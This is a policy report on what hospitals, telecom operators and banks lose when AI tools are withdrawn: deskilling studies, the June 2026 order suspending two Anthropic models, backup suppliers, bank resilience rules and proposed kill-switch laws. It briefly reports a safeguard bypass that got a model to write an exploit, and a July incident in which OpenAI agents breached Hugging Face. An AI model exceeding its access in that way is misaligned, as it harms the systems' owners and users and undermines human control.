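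In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which, unlike adenoma detection, does not require a laboratory result. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before the AI.

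This is reassuring but does not rule out a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Several of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. They had also gained more than a year of practice since the first phase, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

The two studies also differ in that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish figures are the better guide to a one-day outage, and the Norwegian figures to a supplier's permanent withdrawal of the tool. The risk to a hospital would then be greatest in the first days, before its doctors get used to working without AI.

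In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about their study, reports that detection without AI did not decline and that doctors already good at finding adenomas improved. It also notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. All the doctors in the Polish study were highly experienced, so the editorial is less reliable when it says that the decline there was greatest among less experienced doctors.

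*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same Japanese data, reports that doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors working with it, and invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI may draw attention to tiny, mostly harmless growths at the expense of dangerous ones. This needs confirmation because the study did not assign patients at random. Still, a hospital whose detection rate stays steady could miss a change in how many dangerous growths its doctors find.

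This evidence suggests that experienced doctors could lose some skill temporarily but are unlikely to suffer a large permanent loss. None of the three studies covers doctors who trained with AI and have never worked without it.

### What would prove that a manual fallback works

Many emergency plans say that staff will revert to manual methods. To find out whether staff can do this, a hospital has to check who is on duty, what happens when the tool is actually switched off, how good the results are and how long that quality lasts.

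A hospital needs enough staff to run its paper system even at the worst time of the week. If that takes six people, including porters and someone to type up the records, the hospital should be able to name those six for a Sunday night. At least some drills should include people who joined after the hospital adopted the AI tool, since they are the most likely to struggle without it and will eventually make up the whole staff.

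In a useful drill, the hospital switches the tool off during real work, with senior staff standing by, and does not pick its best team for the day. It also switches off whatever would fail along with the tool, such as the shared login or the network printers. A tabletop discussion can reveal a missing telephone number, but it can't test whether doctors can still spot polyps without the tool.

To judge the results, the hospital needs a measurement from before it introduced the AI, because comparing unaided doctors only with AI-assisted ones shows what the tool adds but not how much skill the doctors have lost. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% with reasonable certainty takes about 800 examinations before the AI was introduced and 800 after. A unit that does 20 a day and works without AI one day in five will need 200 working days, most of a year, to collect the second 800. The unit should also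 count large adenomas and cancers, though these are so rare that several hospitals would have to pool their figures.

If the AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the trials, each day of 20 patients examined without it leaves one or two of them with an adenoma that the doctor would otherwise have found. Experienced doctors may miss almost nothing extra, since the Norwegian study found no significant benefit from the AI for them. Trainees are likely to miss more, so a hospital could test them partly on recorded examinations in which specialists have already marked every polyp. They would still need some practice on patients, because recordings don't test whether a trainee can steer the camera well enough to bring a polyp into view.

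A hospital's ability to work on paper for weeks is the hardest thing to prove, because no hospital will switch off its electronic record for three weeks as an exercise. But a hospital can run one ward on paper for two days and check whether errors and delays are worse on the second day. If they are, the paper procedure is unlikely to last through a long cyberattack without more staff or fewer patients. Hospitals can test working without a single AI tool for much longer, because everything else keeps running. The Norwegian doctors worked without their AI tool for months while treating patients as usual, and a hospital that depends on such a tool could have a few doctors at a time do the same.

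## The government order that withdrew two AI models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for every customer for more than two weeks. The models had been working normally, so customers had nothing to shut down and could rely only on a fallback or a replacement.

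### From launch to restoration

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

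The order arrived at 5.21 pm Eastern time on Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not affect the company's other models. News Times (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, reports that Anthropic would need a Commerce Department licence to give any foreign national access, and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

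The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote a letter allowing a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models and said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

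Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms worldwide on 1 July, between 18 and 19 days after the order. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore it on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible", so customers there may have waited longer. The date for Mythos 5 is less clear. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for most Glasswing partners, American and foreign. A note added the next day states that access to both models is restored, but does not specify whether every partner had it back.

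The restored Fable 5 also behaved differently. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique that had worried the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested Fable 5 in June therefore needed to test it again in July. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

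### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

A request to a hosted model usually carries an account key, which does not show the nationality of the person typing. Suppose 200 employees of an engineering firm in Ohio share one key, and 12 of them are foreign nationals. The supplier sees a single American customer. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not stop those 12, because they work in Ohio.

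Anthropic said that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. On a service with 50 million foreign users, even a check that blocked 99% of them would let half a million through, and each could count as a violation of an order backed by criminal penalties.

An American company could not have kept its access by barring its foreign staff from the model, because Anthropic did not separate customers in that way. The government could approve organisations one by one, as the list of 26 June shows, but this took two weeks.

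### The security concern and the objection

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In the South Korean newspaper 경향신문's *‘미토스 수출통제’ AI 장벽 세운 미국…사이버보안 공동 대응 막힌 한국*, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, is quoted as saying that the government first asked Anthropic to stop distributing the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. The newspaper also cites a Politico report that the treasury secretary and the White House cyber director called Amodei the day before the order to try to persuade him.

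In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet the order applied to nationals of every country. Lutnick did not explain in the letter which intelligence uses the models made possible.

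Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow, amounting to a request that the model read particular code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. In Anthropic's tests, other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the single exploit. The company argued that withdrawing a model over one such bypass would halt almost all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

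Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. About 100 security professionals gave it some support, writing in an open letter that models of this class "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to a Tom's Hardware report reproduced by SoylentNews. Others could check Anthropic's claim about rival models if they had Amazon's report, but neither Amazon nor the government seems to have published it. The Commerce Department has not published the technical assessment behind either the order or its withdrawal. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how serious a danger the new classifier removed.

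The legal basis was also doubtful. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it is a stretch to call answering a user's question an export, because the user never receives the model itself. One company sued on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, but doubts about their legality had made no difference to customers in the meantime.

### What Korean and European users lost

On 3 June South Korea's science ministry confirmed that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which helps protect the country's networks, had joined Project Glasswing. The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says* reports that the programme was expanding to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and that its Korean members included Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK Hynix and the telephone company SK Telecom. 경향신문 reports that the Korean members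 lost access to Mythos about ten days after getting it, which disrupted their plans to find and repair weaknesses with the model. It does not report that any network, factory or public service failed.

KISA joined a week before Mythos 5 came out, so its first access must have been to an earlier version. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, but the newspaper does not say whether the Korean members could go back to that earlier version.

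SK Telecom's case was different because the White House had already singled it out. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, which relays WIRED's reporting, officials told Anthropic to cut off the company over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately. SK Telecom denies having such ties. The company employed seven people in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024, according to the report on SoylentNews, though its parent group has much larger interests there. An operator of an essential service can therefore lose access to a model that other customers still have, for reasons related to its owner.

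Reports about Europe are much less detailed. A British legal commentary on Mondaq says the order cut off the UK without warning, and Axios wrote that the loss had "stunted" the cyber capabilities of allies, but did not name them. The order covered all foreign nationals, so any European member of Glasswing must have lost Mythos 5. No European security body or operator seems to have published an account of a service that failed as a result.

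The loss may still have done harm that is hard to see. Suppose a telephone company's security team finds three serious flaws a day with the model and one every two days without it. Over 18 days without the model, the team finds 9 flaws instead of 54. The company's customers notice nothing, but the other 45 flaws stay open longer, and an attacker may find one first.

The June order was also a mild test, because the models had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have built an essential process around them, except any whose software automatically switches to the newest model. The National Law Review, an American legal publication, warns specifically about that setting. A company using it could have lost a model that nobody there had chosen. The order would have done far more damage if it had withdrawn a model that hospitals and grid operators had used for two years.

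### A withdrawal with 76 days' notice

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, a programming tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed a cutoff on 12 November, 76 days later, the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use, and the contract let it cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. Until the cutoff Cursor would keep its existing OpenAI models but get no new ones.

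Cursor already offered models from other suppliers, and its chief executive said that OpenAI accounted for only about 5% of use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reports that users could also connect their own OpenAI accounts, but that this would not work with several features, including automatic code completion and background agents. Users could therefore replace the model and still lose features that depended on it.

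OpenAI extended access past the planned cutoff of 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the tool, now called Grok Build, will also get OpenAI's newer models.

The Cursor case shows why advance notice matters, although Cursor is not critical infrastructure. In 76 days, a customer can list its uses of a model, test another and train its staff while the companies negotiate. In June, customers had only until Friday afternoon. The clause that allowed OpenAI to leave was in a contract that Cursor's users had not signed and probably could not read. A hospital that buys software built on another company's model is in the same position, and should ask its vendor what would allow the model's supplier to cancel.

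### Four replacements

A customer that loses access to a model can switch to an older model from the same supplier, a model from a second supplier, a model run on the customer's own machines, or a process without AI. The table shows which withdrawals leave each option available.

| Replacement | One model withdrawn | One company's models withdrawn | One country's suppliers withdrawn | One cloud lost |
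|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same supplier | Yes, until the supplier retires it | No | No | Only if another cloud also offers it |
| Second supplier | Yes | Yes, if it does not resell the same model | Only if it is based elsewhere | Only if it runs elsewhere |
| Model on own machines | Yes | Yes | Yes for the installed copy, though updates may stop | Yes |
| Process without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it does not need that cloud for its records |

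An older model would have been enough in June, when Opus 4.8 was still available. An older model from the same supplier is the easiest replacement because the account, contract and interface stay the same. According to the commentary on Mondaq, governments are also less likely to disable older models, because the concern is usually about the most powerful ones. But suppliers eventually retire older models. On 11 June, the day before the order, OpenAI gave six months' notice that GPT-5 and several related models would stop accepting requests on 11 December, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Versions that customers have trained further for their own purposes stop on the same day. An emergency plan that names GPT-5 as the backup will therefore not work after that date.

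A second supplier protects an operator if the first goes bankrupt, ends up in a dispute with it or is subject to a government order. But for a Korean or British operator, two American suppliers may offer little protection from the American government. The June order named one company, but Axios notes that an OpenAI model had also gone through government reviews, which OpenAI called unsustainable. If officials distrust the customer, as they did with SK Telecom, they can make the same request to both suppliers.

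A company can run a model on its own machines by downloading an openly published one and keeping all the files. No supplier can then switch it off remotely. A supplier's model hosted in a domestic data centre lacks this protection because, according to the commentary on Mondaq, the supplier can still connect to the data centre and shut the service down. A company that runs its own model has to buy the hardware, hire people who can maintain it and repair security flaws itself. The model will probably be weaker than the best hosted ones, and it may contain the kind of hidden backdoor that Thapa and colleagues describe, so it needs as much testing as any other.

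A process without AI keeps working through all the withdrawals in the table, but it usually handles less work. A hypothetical telephone company receives 3,000 security alerts a day. Its hosted model passes 150 of them to six analysts, who can each examine 50 a day. An older model that passes on 240 would still keep them within their limit of 300. With no model, they can examine only one alert in ten. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which alerts matter most, such as those from the equipment that carries emergency calls, and write a simple filter to select them.

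### What has to be ready before the withdrawal

The customer first needs an inventory of where it uses each model. The National Law Review advises companies to look for indirect uses too, such as a sales platform that calls the model, and to check aliases (names that point to whichever version is current), routing rules and vendors' documents. A backup may be the withdrawn model under another name. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, were the same model.

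A common interface lets the company's programs send requests in one format to any of its models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) recommends keeping the model's name in a single setting, so that switching means changing one line. This helps, but models also differ in price and in the settings they accept. For example, GPT-5 accepted an instruction to make a "minimal" effort, but OpenAI's replacements do not, so a program that still sends it may get an error from a model that is otherwise working. The recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a customer sends in.

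Some model switches happen without an error. According to the same calendar, from 1 December 2026 Google automatically sends requests for two of its older models to newer ones. The service keeps running, but its answers can change before the customer has tested the new model, so a company should also record which model handled each request.

The telephone company can test a replacement on old alerts. Suppose it keeps 40 alerts that turned out to be real attacks, mixed with several thousand false ones. The usual model misses two of the attacks and the replacement misses six. With only 40 attacks, part of this difference may be luck. The company might still accept the replacement for two weeks if analysts also read every alert from the most important equipment. It should decide this before a withdrawal, while there is no rush, and repeat the test whenever either model changes.

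Getting permissions also takes time. A second supplier may not have permission to see customers' data, and a regulator may require a review before the model changes. The National Law Review also advises companies to know which foreign nationals can reach a model, directly or through other software. This information would not have kept the service on in June, but it would help a company comply with a similar order, or if a supplier restored access only to approved groups.

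Contracts give customers little help. The commentary on Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, under which the company may suspend a service that the law prohibits and accepts no liability for the consequences. No contract can oblige a supplier to break an export order. A customer with enough bargaining power could still ask for the longest possible notice of a commercial withdrawal, a refund for any suspension, and help moving its data and tests elsewhere.

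### Whether a second supplier is worth having

A second supplier costs money every month and may never be needed. It also adds another login that attackers could steal and another company that holds sensitive data, and it may run in the same cloud as the first.

The most damaging of these objections is that two suppliers may share a cloud. If each supplier is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are unconnected, both are down at once 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year. If half of each supplier's downtime comes from a shared cloud, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The customer should ask where each model runs before paying for the second. Buying the same model through two clouds protects against a cloud outage, but not against a withdrawal like the one in June, after which Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on three other companies' clouds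 as well as its own platforms.

The other costs are easier to limit. The telephone company could send one alert in twenty to the second supplier, with customers' names removed. If prices are similar, this would add about 5% to its bill for model use. The account needs permission to read alerts but not to change any equipment. Staff time to maintain two sets of instructions and tests will probably cost more than the model.

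This is still more than many uses need. If a utility uses AI to draft maintenance reports, its staff can write them for a month instead. A second supplier makes sense where the work cannot wait, people cannot do enough of it, and an older or locally installed model would not do it well enough.

### Depending on another country's suppliers

The order strengthened calls in South Korea for "sovereign AI", meaning models that a country develops, runs and controls itself. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wrote that he had long warned of export controls on the best models and that such withdrawals could happen again at any time, according to 경향신문. Lee Hae-min, a member of parliament, wanted Korea to have its own model for the most secret work and to keep suppliers competing to serve industry. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*,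 also reports calls for Korea to use its position in the chip supply chain, since American AI companies need Korean memory chips as much as Korea needs their models.

A domestic model would have remained available after the American order. But if a government requires its operators to use a weaker domestic model every day, they give up some protection against attackers to guard against a rare withdrawal. A domestic supplier can also go bankrupt or release a faulty update, and its own government can order it to stop service, especially if proposals for compulsory shutdown powers become law.

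An operator can get much of the benefit without waiting for a national model to catch up. It can use the best foreign model on ordinary days and keep a smaller, openly published model on its own machines for work that cannot stop. The telephone company would need the smaller model only for alerts from its most important equipment, perhaps 300 of the 3,000, which is a much easier job than matching Mythos 5. For one day each month, it should disconnect the foreign model and run the smaller one on real alerts, because a model that has sat unused since it was installed may not start.

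## Bank rules for losing an AI supplier

Banks in the United Kingdom and the European Union are legally required to prepare for losing a technology supplier, including an AI supplier. The rules suit a model that disappears overnight, as two did in June 2026. They are less good at catching silent degradation, because the model keeps answering as its quality falls.

### What a bank has to plan for

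The UK rules on operational resilience come from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. According to Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, the rules require a firm to name its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each one, meaning the maximum tolerable disruption. The firm must then map the people, systems and suppliers behind each service, and test whether it would stay within the tolerance in severe but plausible events.

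A bank that makes personal loans might decide that its customers can wait at most two working days for a decision. Its map would include the AI model that scores applications, the cloud where the model runs, the agency that supplies credit records, and the staff who can decide by hand. The bank could test its plans by assuming that the model's supplier closes its service on a Friday evening, then checking whether applicants would still get their answers in time the next week. If not, the bank has to add staff or find a second model. The transitional period ended in 2025, so the bank must now stay within its tolerance.

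The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers many of the same topics but goes into more detail about computer systems and contracts. Banks must report serious incidents and regularly test the systems behind their critical functions. If a supplier supports a critical function, the bank also needs an exit plan for moving the work elsewhere without interrupting the service.

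DORA also lets European authorities oversee suppliers that many financial firms depend on. They had designated 19 by July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. Some of the largest are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported doubts about how much control European regulators would have over cloud companies, even though the list includes some of the companies' EU subsidiaries.

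### Fit for use, or able to do without it

The EU AI Act is closer to a product-safety law. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and classes those that score individuals for loans as high-risk. High-risk systems need good data, documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy. The main duties for these systems apply from December 2027.

A lending model could meet all these requirements and still leave the bank unable to lend on the day its supplier goes bankrupt. Shelby's central argument is that the AI Act and similar standards address whether a system is fit to rely on, while the resilience rules address whether the service can continue without it.

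The two questions overlap when a model gets worse, because its errors are both a defect in the product and a failure of the service. Shelby writes that different departments usually deal with the two sets of rules and rarely share a list of the bank's AI systems. The specialists who check models may then notice rising errors but be unable to call in extra staff, while the team that could call them in sees only that the system is running. He wants the departments to combine their lists, which would take little effort and seems right regardless of the rest of his proposal.

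### Shelby's five steps

Shelby, a computer scientist at Oxford, proposes a way to bring AI under the resilience rules that banks already follow. A bank would first list every AI component that each important service relies on, including those inside products it bought for another purpose.

The second step ranks each component by criticality, meaning how much the service depends on it, and by substitutability. Shelby calls a component "substitutable" if another model or supplier can replace it, "degradable" if the service can fall back on a simpler process such as manual work, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. He combines the two rankings into four tiers.

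| Tier | Dependence on the AI | Without the AI | What Shelby recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | The service stops | Assurance from the supplier, an exit plan, attention from the board, and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Another model or a simpler process takes over | A tolerance for working without the AI, and regular practice |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can replace the component | Monitoring, in case critical services come to depend on it |
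| 4 | Low | Another model takes over | Ordinary monitoring and control of changes |

One of his examples is a bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. The model belongs in tier 2 if the bank keeps the old rules up to date, but moves to tier 1 if the bank scraps them, even though the model itself is the same.

In the third step, the bank extends its impact tolerance to cover wrong answers as well as missing ones. It decides in advance how bad the answers may get before it treats the model as having failed.

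On the fallback, the fourth step, Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight counts only if the bank has enough people who can still do the work without the AI and who practise doing it. This fits the Polish study in which doctors, after they had begun using AI, found fewer growths without it than before.

In the fifth step, the bank adds up its dependence on each supplier. A supplier whose model answers customers, checks documents and helps office staff may be critical to the bank even if none of those uses is critical alone.

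Shelby supports his proposal with three stylised examples rather than a trial at a real bank. The tiers also leave a lot to judgement, since two banks could disagree about whether the same model has high or low criticality. He suggests a score based on the time and effort needed to replace a component would help. He also admits that the third step is much harder with a model the bank reaches over the internet, because the supplier can change it without notice.

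His remark about fallbacks is a little too strong, because a bank with a tenth of the staff it needs can still handle the most urgent tenth of its cases. But the problem he describes appears to be common. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms about AI in 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract for their most important AI systems from outside suppliers. A contract may entitle a bank to compensation, but the bank would still need another way to decide loan applications.

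### A lending model that gets worse without stopping

Shelby describes a lender whose model makes worse decisions as the firm expands to a new group of customers. Invented numbers illustrate what such a lender would need to measure.

Suppose the bank gets 1,000 loan applications each working day, and its model decides all of them within seconds. At first 2% of the decisions are wrong, meaning an experienced underwriter (a person who judges loan applications) would have decided differently on the same information. The bank then begins advertising to self-employed people, whose irregular incomes the model has rarely seen. Over 12 weeks the error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 8%, or from 20 wrong decisions a day to 80.

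Because the model answers every request throughout, the bank records no disruption against its tolerance of two working days. But it has made about 1,800 more wrong decisions than it would have at the old error rate, lending to some people who cannot repay and refusing others who could. If the model had instead gone down for a day, everyone at the bank would have known, and 1,000 people would have waited a little longer for a decision.

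The bank can add a second tolerance that allows no more than 5% of decisions to be wrong in any week. This doesn't require new rules because, according to Shelby's summary, the UK regime allows a tolerance to limit the extent of a disruption as well as its length.

Measuring the error rate takes more effort than measuring downtime. The bank can't rely on loan defaults, because they take months or years to appear and occur only among applicants it approved. Underwriters could instead assess a random sample of 100 applications a day without seeing the model's answers. A week's sample of 500 would contain about 10 errors at the original rate of 2% and about 25 at the limit of 5%.

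The trigger for stopping should be lower than the tolerance, just as a chemical plant shuts down before the pressure reaches the vessel's limit. Suppose the bank stops the model when a week's sample reaches 20 errors, or 4%. While the true rate is 2%, chance alone would cause a stop in only about one week in 300. In the 12-week decline, the trigger would probably stop the model by the end of the fifth week. By then the model would have made about 310 extra wrong decisions, instead of 1,800.

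A smaller sample would take less work but be much less reliable. With 20 applications a day, or 100 a week, the same 4% trigger would be four errors. A model working normally would reach that by chance about one week in seven, so the staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

### How many people the bank needs

If an underwriter can decide 20 applications a day, a bank needs five underwriters to check a daily sample of 100, and 50 to decide all 1,000 applications without the model. Few banks would pay another 45 people just to be ready for a failure. A fixed set of rules could settle the clear cases, such as applicants with large debts and no income. If it settles 700 of the 1,000, the remaining 300 need 15 underwriters.

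With only the five people who check the sample, the bank would decide 100 of those 300 and add 200 to the queue each day. By the end of the first day, a new applicant would have to wait two days, and on the second day the bank would exceed its tolerance. It therefore needs another ten people, perhaps from other departments, who decide loans by hand often enough to stay good at it. They must also be available throughout the repair, which could take six weeks if the bank has to retrain and test the model.

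In this case the bank could stop using the model for some applications and keep it for the rest. Suppose the model gets 32% of decisions about self-employed applicants wrong and 2% of the others. By week 12, the self-employed make up a fifth of applications, and reviewing theirs without the model requires ten more underwriters. Earlier, when the overall error rate passes 4%, they submit only about 67 applications a day, which four underwriters can handle. Detecting the problem early therefore reduces both the staff needed for the fallback and the number of bad decisions. But the bank can stop the model partially only if it can tell which applicants the errors affect. If the supplier has changed the model and errors appear in every group, the bank has to stop using it completely.

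The bank also needs to know how often its people are wrong. If hurried underwriters and old rules would get 6% of decisions wrong, handing them every decision when the model's error rate reaches 4% would increase errors. Before setting the trigger, the bank could estimate their error rate by having two underwriters decide some of the same applications during an exercise at full workload.

Stopping the model may take several steps. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, reports that several heads of security found in tests that some AI services would not stop at once and that staff had to isolate them in stages. Leach works for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and wrote the article with help from Rubrik, which sells recovery products, but a bank can easily check this itself.

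Before returning the repaired model to service, the lender should test it on applications from the bad weeks, especially those from self-employed people. It also has to find the applicants the model wrongly refused, which requires a record of the information and model version behind each decision.

### Where supervision stood in late 2026

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI, the most capable models. They warned that these models can already exceed the cyber skills of a trained person, at greater speed and lower cost. Firms should therefore fix weaknesses faster, manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly. The statement is mainly about attackers who use AI, not banks that lose access to it, and the three bodies say they do not intend it to introduce new expectations.

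The FCA's advice on banks' own AI also applies existing rules. In October it published examples of good and poor practice without proposing new rules, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* explains. An FCA executive said in a speech the same day that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The regulator also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. These reports could reveal silent degradation across many banks, but only where banks measure errors.

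The UK also has powers over suppliers themselves. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act (*Part XVIII Recognised investment exchanges, clearing houses, CSDs and other parties*), the Treasury may designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered units of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

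The list therefore includes cloud companies but no company whose main business is developing AI models. Microsoft and Google also sell access to AI models through their clouds, but oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial sector. The Treasury's July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, does not specify whether those services include AI models.

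In January, the Treasury Committee, a group of members of parliament, recommended that the Treasury designate critical AI and cloud providers. The committee welcomed the July decision but said the government may need to consider specific AI companies as banks use more AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026).

Designating an AI company would let regulators demand information from it, assess its resilience and enforce rules on it. They could ask how much notice it gives before changing a model, which a small bank lacks the bargaining power to insist on by itself. But designation could not guarantee supply. A British regulator could not have overruled the American order that withdrew two models in June. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* states that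 banks remain responsible for their own contingency planning.

### When every bank has the same backup

A plan to switch suppliers can pass every test at one bank and still fail when all banks need it at once. Suppose ten banks each send 100,000 requests an hour to one AI supplier, and all name the same backup, which can handle only 300,000 more an hour. The switch works when one bank tests it, but if the first supplier fails, the banks send the backup a million requests an hour, and it can answer fewer than a third of them. The backup's existing customers may also get slower answers.

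The market is concentrated enough to make this plausible. In the 2026 survey, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) gave 44% for the top three, though the firms and questions have changed since. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of the financial firms surveyed worldwide used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, so at least 33% used both OpenAI's and Google's. The figures don't cover which suppliers firms name as backups, but a bank that lost one of these three would probably turn to another.

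Banks that choose different backups may still depend on the same cloud provider, because three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships with cloud and computing providers in the UK survey.

This concern applies less to some kinds of AI. Firms had built 61% of the systems in the survey themselves, and 47% of the most important ones. A bank that trained its own lending model and runs it on its own machines does not need a second supplier for it. A shortage would mainly affect work that uses the large general models, such as answering customers or reading documents, and some of that work can wait a few days.

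A bank can't tell whether its backup supplier could handle the demand if other banks switched too, because it doesn't know what they have planned. Regulators could ask every bank which supplier it would switch to and how many requests it would send, then compare the total for each supplier with the spare capacity that supplier can show. They could also have several large banks switch suppliers on the same morning, which would test the suppliers as well as the banks.

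A bank could pay its second supplier to reserve capacity for work that cannot wait. For the rest of its minimum service, it should have a fallback that needs no outside model. The lender could keep its fixed rules and 15 underwriters for that purpose, and use the second AI supplier to shorten the queue if that supplier has spare capacity. Forcing banks to split their work evenly among suppliers would be a poor remedy, since it would leave some with a worse model every day.

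## Legal powers to shut down AI and the services that depend on it

Three bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 are meant to ensure that someone can stop an out-of-control AI system. The sponsors of two of them cited the July incident in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The most detailed bill would let the government order a developer to switch off a model that thousands of organisations use, but the hospitals and utilities among them would have to find their own way of working without it.

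### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, would apply to very few companies. The draft that Lieu posted, dated 13 July, covers systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to outside customers and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patients' notes would not be covered, so any order under the Act would go to the model's supplier.

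Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end customers' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would write the detailed rule within 90 days.

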